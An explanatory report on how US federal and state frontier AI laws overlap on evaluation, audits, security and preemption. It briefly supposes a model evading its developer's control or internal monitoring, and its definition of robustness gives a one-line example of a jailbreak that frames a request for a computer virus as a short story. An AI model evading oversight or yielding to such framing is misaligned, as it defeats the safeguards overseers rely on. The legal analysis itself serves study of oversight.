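# How US federal and state AI safety legislation overlap on evaluation, interpretability and security

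## Who makes AI safety policy in the United States, and in what terms?

In the United States, Congress, the President, federal agencies and state legislatures all make policy on the safety of advanced AI. Federal work consists mainly of research programmes, presidential orders and tests that AI companies agree to. A few states, including California and New York, have instead passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. Federal and state policymakers are concerned about much the same dangers: AI that helps someone build a weapon, AI that breaks into computer networks, and theft of the AI itself. They differ greatly in what they can make companies do about these dangers.

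### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the main state laws and federal bills. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. Because the threshold measures training computation rather than capability, a more efficient training method could produce a very capable model that falls below it. The White House's main policy paper on AI, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets no numerical threshold and refers only to "the most powerful AI systems". The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

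Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that helps an amateur grow and release a deadly pathogen would qualify. A model that rejects job applicants because of their race causes a different kind of harm, which legislators address in other laws. The nearest federal phrase is "national security risks", which has no casualty threshold. The White House's examples are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

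An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including attempts to make it fail. Testers might give a model a hundred known software flaws and count how many it can exploit. Federal usage is broader, since the White House also includes tests of whether an AI tool performs reliably in a regulated industry, which may be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's outputs by examining its internal workings. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) defines it more informally as "the science of understanding how AI works under the hood". A researcher might find a pattern of activity inside a model that appears whenever it gives medical advice, suppress the pattern, and see whether the advice changes. An evaluation, by contrast, can examine only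 the model's outputs.

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working as its developer intended when given unusual or hostile inputs. A model lacks robustness if it refuses a plain request for a computer virus but complies when the user presents the request as part of a short story.

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines and train away its refusals. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight.

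### What each legal form can do

A statute is an act of Congress and the strongest form of federal policy. Through a statute, Congress can give orders to private companies, attach penalties, empower an agency to write detailed rules, and override state law. It has done little of this for AI. The Weaker Party's *From CRS* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a summary by Congress's research service, reports that as of April 2026 Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, only more targeted provisions. One example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses sexually explicit deepfakes.

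In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, described it as the latest attempt to override state AI laws. Companies have no legal duty to follow the draft unless it is enacted.

An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to the President's own departments and agencies. It has legal force only if it rests on powers that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Orders usually affect companies indirectly, through what agencies buy, fund or enforce. For instance, the White House wants the government to contract only with developers of language models that are free of "top-down ideological bias", but this matters little to a developer that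 sells nothing to the government. Orders are also easier to undo than statutes, because a President can rescind them without Congress. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

A policy plan has even less legal force. It sets out what an administration wants its agencies to do, but it takes effect only through orders, budgets or statutes.

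Under a voluntary agreement, a company might promise to let government staff test a model before release. Officials can conclude such agreements quickly and include technical detail that no legislature would attempt. But a company can refuse to sign, and it can later stop complying unless a contract makes the terms enforceable.

State laws bind companies just as federal statutes do. States can pass them without special permission because they hold the police power, a general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counted more than 149 key laws on AI and its risks enacted by at least 40 states since 2019, on subjects including health care and hiring. A small share of these laws cover frontier models. All of them must be consistent with the Constitution and federal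 statutes, and White House directives do not change that requirement.

### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts derive from it the doctrine of preemption, under which federal law displaces state law, either expressly or by implication from a federal scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives examples of both kinds.

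Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The same law contains a savings clause, a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption. Under this clause, states may still regulate the sale and use of pesticides as long as they do not permit what federal law prohibits.

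Courts infer field preemption, even without an explicit statement in the statute, when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, or when the federal interest is dominant. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state, because Congress already had a complete registration scheme. The state law did not contradict the federal one, but it regulated a field that Congress had taken over. Nuclear safety is another such field, but a state's reasons for a law can matter there. The Court let California make new nuclear plants conditional on adequate waste storage because it accepted that the state had a rationale other than safety.

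Under conflict preemption, a state rule gives way to federal law if a company cannot comply with both, or if the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose Congress gave AI developers ten days to report an incident and a state gave them three. A developer could comply with both by reporting within three days. But if Congress meant ten days as a ceiling, the most that any government may demand, the state's shorter deadline would be an obstacle and would be preempted. If Congress meant ten days as a floor, which bars only weaker state rules, the state's deadline would stand.

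Even a carefully drafted federal statute can leave unclear whether it displaces state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court read a car-safety statute together with its savings clause and found that the statute did not expressly displace certain lawsuits under state law, but held that federal safety rules displaced them by implication. There is also a presumption in the states' favor that Congress does not mean to override their traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. The justices have applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it still holds where a statute has an express preemption clause.

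All these doctrines start from something Congress has done. An agency can displace state law too, but only with power that Congress has given it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, wanted state regulators to use its depreciation methods for telephone equipment when they set rates for calls within their states. The commission's side argued, among other things, that the states' methods frustrated a federal policy of more competition. The Court held that the Communications Act kept the commission out of such matters, however sensible the policy might be, because an agency "may not confer power upon itself".

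On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026), which targets state AI laws. Bullock (2025) argues in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not and could not preempt any state law, because a president generally cannot do so alone. Sehgal (2026) also says in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a set of slides on the Vermont legislature's website, that an executive order cannot directly displace a state law, although a federal regulation can.

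The qualifiers "generally" and "directly" matter in those sentences. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), by a legal advocacy group, treats executive orders as capable of preempting state law if they are "valid", meaning that they rest on a statute or on the President's own constitutional powers. The two positions differ less than they seem to. An order might well displace state law if it carried out a power from Congress to set national AI rules, but no statute grants such a power in general terms.

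### The federal bodies and the AI Action Plan

A handful of agencies do much of the federal technical work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and guidance that are generally voluntary for companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, evaluates AI models; it was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research with possible military uses. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research, much of it at universities. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security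 Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend against cyberattacks.

The AI Action Plan gives most of these bodies something to do. President Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, with a deadline of 180 days according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, which also counts 90 specific actions in it. The administration released the text on 23 July 2025, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, set out its three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Safety is therefore one strand in a document mostly about winning a race with China. Four of its goals bear on the same ground as the state laws:

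- DARPA, with CAISI and NSF, is to run a research programme on interpretability, on ways to keep AI systems under control, and on robustness against attack.
- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies are to build an "evaluations ecosystem", which means better methods of testing, guidance for federal agencies, and secure sites for trying out AI systems.
- CAISI is to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that develop them.
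- The Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI are to help developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders, alongside wider work on secure AI systems and incident response.

The NSA does not appear by name, although "national security agencies" do.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) does not bind companies. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed it as presidential advisers, describe its contents as "policy recommendations" for the administration to carry out. AGORA labels the plan "enacted", which could mislead readers into thinking Congress voted for it, but also notes that it applies primarily to the government and not to the private sector. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the sections on testing and interpretability but thought the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies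 did with it. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the plan would stay "aspirational" without money, staff and timelines, and the administration was then making deep cuts to budgets and personnel.

### When a state rule matches a federal goal

The four goals and the state laws share vocabulary on testing, security and incidents, but this is weak evidence that they share a policy. A state rule and a federal measure fully match only if they have the same aim, use the same instrument and are equally binding.

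The aim is the problem the measure is meant to solve. The White House wants interpretability research largely because the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict. This is close to a state's concern for public safety, but not identical. The instrument is the means of solving the problem, such as a duty to disclose, an outside audit, a research grant or a test by government staff. Binding force concerns who must comply and what happens if they refuse. A federal bill that copied a state's disclosure duty word for word would have the same aim and instrument, but no binding force until Congress passed it. A state duty to publish test results and a federal programme to invent tests share only an aim.

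## What do the state frontier AI laws require?

Three states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

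The three laws share most of their wording. Another law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a common "core regulatory template". That template is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original RAISE Act in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat most of SB 53's definitions word for word.

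### Who must comply, and for which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a frontier model, or starts training one that it intends to take past the threshold of 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold matches a number in President Biden's rescinded order on AI.

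A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI, so the definition could cover a new AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain but not an independent start-up with an equally capable model and little revenue.

Most duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three laws applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that released a frontier model and published nothing would break SB 53 but would not be liable for its civil penalty.

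The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than its casualty and damage figures suggest. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
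- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list of weapons omits conventional explosives, which the White House includes among its national security risks. The condition about human oversight leaves a larger gap. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid and supervised every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, even if it caused several billion dollars of damage. The laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

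| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for a large developer | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
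| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish and follow a plan that covers ten topics | Same topics, which the plan must describe "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Report at release | All frontier developers: basic facts, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers: also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
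| Internal use of models | Large developers send the state emergency office a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule | Same, to the state emergency management agency, which must agree to any other schedule |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers; employees can sue | No section on whistleblowers | Same duties as California, but no right to sue under the act |
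| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office can fine developers over disclosure statements | Attorney General; the emergency agency can fine developers over disclosure statements |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is a registration form. A large developer must list its main owners, its offices in the state and people officials can contact. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. If it operates without a current statement, it risks a fine of $1,000 a day. California has no such register.

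New York's new office can also write rules, including rules that add to what developers must report or publish, so these duties could grow without another vote by the legislature. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

### How a company's own plan becomes binding

The frontier AI framework began as a voluntary industry practice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe such policies as commitments to take particular safety measures if a model crosses particular thresholds of dangerous capability. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks of this kind, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 makes publication compulsory for large developers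 and makes them legally answerable for keeping to what they publish. It works in five steps:

1. The developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how it will test for them. It might treat a model as dangerous if, in a trial, biology students who use it can plan the production of a pathogen much faster than students who use only a search engine. The state does not set the threshold.
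2. The developer decides what it will do about a model that crosses the threshold. It could add filters that block certain answers, limit who may use the model, or delay its release.
3. It publishes a framework that sets out these choices. The framework must also cover, among other topics, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents and the risks of using models inside the company.
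4. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card, the technical document that developers often release with a model.
5. It must do what its framework commits it to do. If it does not, or if it fails to publish a required document or lies about its compliance, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

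No official has to approve the framework. The developer must review it at least once a year but may change it at any time. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can lower a threshold before explaining why. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

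The reports on internal use cover the period before the public has access to a model. A company might use a new model for months to write software, and the model might evade the company's monitoring during that time. The framework must explain how the developer assesses such risks, and the state then receives summaries of the assessments. In all three states these summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders must rely on officials to notice a problem and act.

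Officials learn almost everything from the developer, so employees are an important check. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover the same problems must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

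California also gives covered employees unusually strong legal footing when they sue. If an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees if she wins. Illinois legislators copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous reporting channel but none of these court procedures, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, so any protection there must come from other laws.

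### What a lax threshold lets through

The laws penalize a developer for breaking its safety commitments, but not for releasing an unsafe model as such. A hypothetical company, Larkfield AI, with $2 billion in revenue, illustrates how much discretion this leaves developers.

Larkfield's framework treats a model as a biological danger only if people with no scientific training can use it to complete every step of producing a deadly virus. When Larkfield tests a new model, none of the untrained participants completes every step, but graduate students in biology do, in a third of the time a similar group needs without the model. The model has not crossed Larkfield's own threshold, so the framework requires no extra safeguards. Larkfield releases the model to everyone, publishes an honest summary of the trial and states that no outside evaluator took part.

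On a plain reading of the three texts, Larkfield has complied. A more careful competitor might promise a month of outside testing for every model but once cut the testing to three weeks to meet a launch date. It would then have failed to follow its framework and could owe a penalty, even if the model was harmless. Developers that promise more have more ways to break the law, so their lawyers have a reason to recommend vague and modest promises.

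How much this matters depends partly on how prosecutors and courts read the duty to publish. An attorney general could argue that a framework with almost no content does not "describe" how the developer sets thresholds. That argument would be stronger in New York, where the description must be detailed. It would not help against Larkfield, whose threshold is clear, but the ban on misleading statements might. If Larkfield advertised its model as posing no serious biological risk, the result for the graduate students would be good evidence that the claim was misleading.

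The better defence of the design is that Larkfield has to publish its threshold and a summary of its results. Customers, journalists, insurers, rival researchers and legislators can compare them with other companies' and ask why Larkfield's are so weak, and legislators can pass a stricter law. There is also a reasonable case against writing thresholds into a statute, because the science of testing is young and a number chosen in 2025 might be useless two years later. But publicity only works if someone acts on it, and none of the three laws requires anyone to do so.

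An outside audit like those Illinois will require would find that Larkfield had followed its plan. If the model later contributed to a mass poisoning, Larkfield would have to report the incident, but SB 53 has no penalty for the deaths themselves. Victims would have to sue under ordinary liability law, which all three acts leave in place.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and 0.05 percent of Larkfield's revenue. A developer could owe several penalties, but a company about to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a launch might accept that. A lawsuit could do more damage by making documents public and putting contracts at risk.

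### From SB 1047 to a shared template

Before writing SB 53, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. The technology industry lobbied hard over the bill, according to *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a briefing by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

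Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and asked it for a framework for regulating such models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations. The Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch" bill that relies on transparency to hold developers accountable. The findings at the start of SB 53 likewise praise the working group's principles and present public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the main tools.

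The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a later legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The analysis also shows that amendments of 5 September 2025 added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now the law's formal name, to the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that his signing statement described it as a blueprint for other states.

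By then, New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act of June 2025. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In MultiState's summary, the bill also barred developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

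That limit would have changed Larkfield's position, because a company could not have met it simply by following its own framework. How much is less certain. If the limit depended on the developer's own judgment of the risk, an attorney general would have had to show that Larkfield knew its model was too dangerous or had judged the risk dishonestly.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded to the legislature's RAISE Act with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stronger terms back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements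 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendment repealed the whole of the earlier text. The replacement has no limit on dangerous releases, although Hochul's complaint about specificity might have suggested a more precise one. The only remaining ban on release is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. The maximum penalties are now a tenth of what the legislature first approved.

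New York's law goes further than SB 53 in several ways. It requires detailed frameworks, allows a state office to make rules, sets higher penalties for repeat violations, and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. These changes are improvements for officials who want information quickly, but they do not restore any role for the state in judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

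### Illinois and the states that stopped short

Illinois legislators had more than one approach to choose from. On 3 February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which had the same title as the eventual law and similar duties. The next day Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under his bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms from its model unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer could also have met the publication requirements by accepting European Union safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

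SB 3444 would have given developers a large reward for publishing, since a company such as Larkfield could have used its published documents as part of its defence against people its model had harmed. SB 315 offers no such protection, because its duties add to those under other laws. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the President should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

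Like the federal government, the states are concerned about a patchwork of rules beneath them. Illinois gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, which stops cities from passing their own laws. California's SB 53 has a similar clause, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists this among Illinois's distinctive features. The California clause overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

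Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would instead have licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Such a body could have told Larkfield that its threshold was too lax. The version Virginia enacted in 2026 only directs a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The White House opposed another frontier bill, Utah's HB 286.

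### When official evidence will appear

Officials will have to publish or pass on some evidence of how the laws work, but most of it is still to come. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by the same date. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

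The incident and whistleblower figures will be anonymous and combined, so they may show how many reports the state received without revealing which company had a problem. They also cannot show how many incidents developers failed to report. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can at least see which companies accept that the laws apply to them.

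## Who must test and audit frontier models?

A developer can test its own model or let outsiders test it. It can also hire an auditor to check that it followed its frontier AI framework, or submit to an independent verification organization (IVO), which judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Each of these arrangements leaves less to the developer's judgment than the one before. Three states require developers to do their own reporting, and one of them also requires a compliance audit. No state or federal law yet requires an IVO assessment, although a bill in Congress would require one for the largest developers.

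| Arrangement | Question to settle | Where it appears | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests and reports | What did the developer find? | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes in California; in New York from 2027; in Illinois in stages from 2027 |
| Third party evaluates the model | What can someone outside the company find? | The same three laws | Only the duty to disclose what part outsiders played |
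| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its own framework? | SB 315; FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes in Illinois from 2028; the federal bill has no force |
| IVO assessment | Are the safeguards adequate? | SB 813 in California; FRONTIER Act | No: optional in California, and the federal bill has no force |

### Tests by the developer and by outsiders

The state laws impose a duty to test only indirectly, by requiring large developers to run the tests promised in the frameworks they write themselves. A large developer must also disclose what part third parties played in its evaluations, but it doesn't have to involve any. The disclosure may reveal little about the quality of outside work, because a brief summary could describe evaluators the same way whether they had a month with a model stripped of its filters or two days with the public version. Government staff at CAISI also evaluate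 models, under agreements that companies are free to decline.

### The Illinois compliance audit

Illinois will require independent verification of compliance from 2028, while California and New York rely on self-reporting, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says Illinois's annual audit has "no analog in California or New York law". Advocates had pushed for audits in both of those states, but the provisions did not become law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

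The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Republicans supported the bill, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers.

Illinois requires a third-party auditor to examine the developer's conduct, so DLA Piper (2026) could mislead readers by calling it the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. If a framework promises a week of tests before every release and a sign-off by a safety committee, the auditor would compare test logs, release dates and the committee's minutes, and might discover that the committee signed two days after the launch. Outsiders could hardly learn this any other way, so the audit closes a gap in SB 53, although the auditor could do much of the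 work without running the model.

Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments (*Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California bills on auditing, which CIO Dive reported together as a framework for third-party evaluation and audits. The bills serve different purposes, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of that bill, noted that California had not enacted an independent audit requirement, and it still has not.

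SB 813 creates an official designation for expert AI auditors, who become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and changes in its funding, but does not have to report its findings about any particular developer.

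The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and the text supports that description. Developers do not have to engage an IVO to build or release a model, and a designation is not an endorsement of any model.

In return, a developer gets a modest benefit if it is sued over harm from a model. The fact that an audit met a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could consider the audit and still find that the developer had been careless.

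Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. The March 2025 version would have given a developer civil immunity for harm from a model certified by a private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care and required the injured person to rebut that presumption, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions, which protects victims but leaves developers little reason to volunteer for an assessment that might go badly.

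AB 1405, by contrast, sets compulsory rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hired an auditor to check its compliance with SB 53, that audit would seem to be covered, even though SB 53 does not require it.

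To register, an auditor supplies its credentials, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The audit report must describe each deficiency and any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Auditors that break the rules can lose their registration. Licensed accountants and accounting firms may instead follow their profession's standards for reports and independence.

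### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would require an Illinois-style compliance audit for large frontier developers and ongoing IVO assessment for a smaller group of "very large" ones. It would also displace the state audit rules.

The compliance audit would be annual. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, but the developer could require it to read sensitive material on site and take no notes away. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

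IVO assessment is a larger change, because someone outside the company would judge the framework itself. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, how it would keep up with new technology, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

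An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it neglected its duties under the act. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure was due to the developer's refusal to carry that remedy out. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It may also tempt an IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

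Once a developer had hired an IVO, the assessment would run in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

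If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The whole process also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

An adverse report would not automatically stop a release. The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, skipping a required response or misrepresenting the facts. It does not list failure to meet the safety standard among these violations. The effect of an IVO's findings would depend heavily on rules the Under Secretary would have to write on when corrective action is mandatory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a provisional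 order that lasts up to 45 days and a final order that lasts up to 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

### When do benefits outweigh catastrophic risk?

IVOs would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. It gives no formula, but a natural way to apply the definition is to compare expected values.

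Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $40 billion of benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion. The expected benefits are four times as large, so the model passes, with an expected death toll of 1,000.

Many people would find that result hard to accept, especially if a cheap filter could halve the risk. On a plain reading, the developer would not need the filter, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. The standard also becomes easier to meet as models become more useful, even if they become no safer. The definition does not settle which benefits count. If a competitor already sells a nearly identical service, the model might add only $2 billion of benefits to what customers have today, and it would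 fail the standard if only those added benefits counted.

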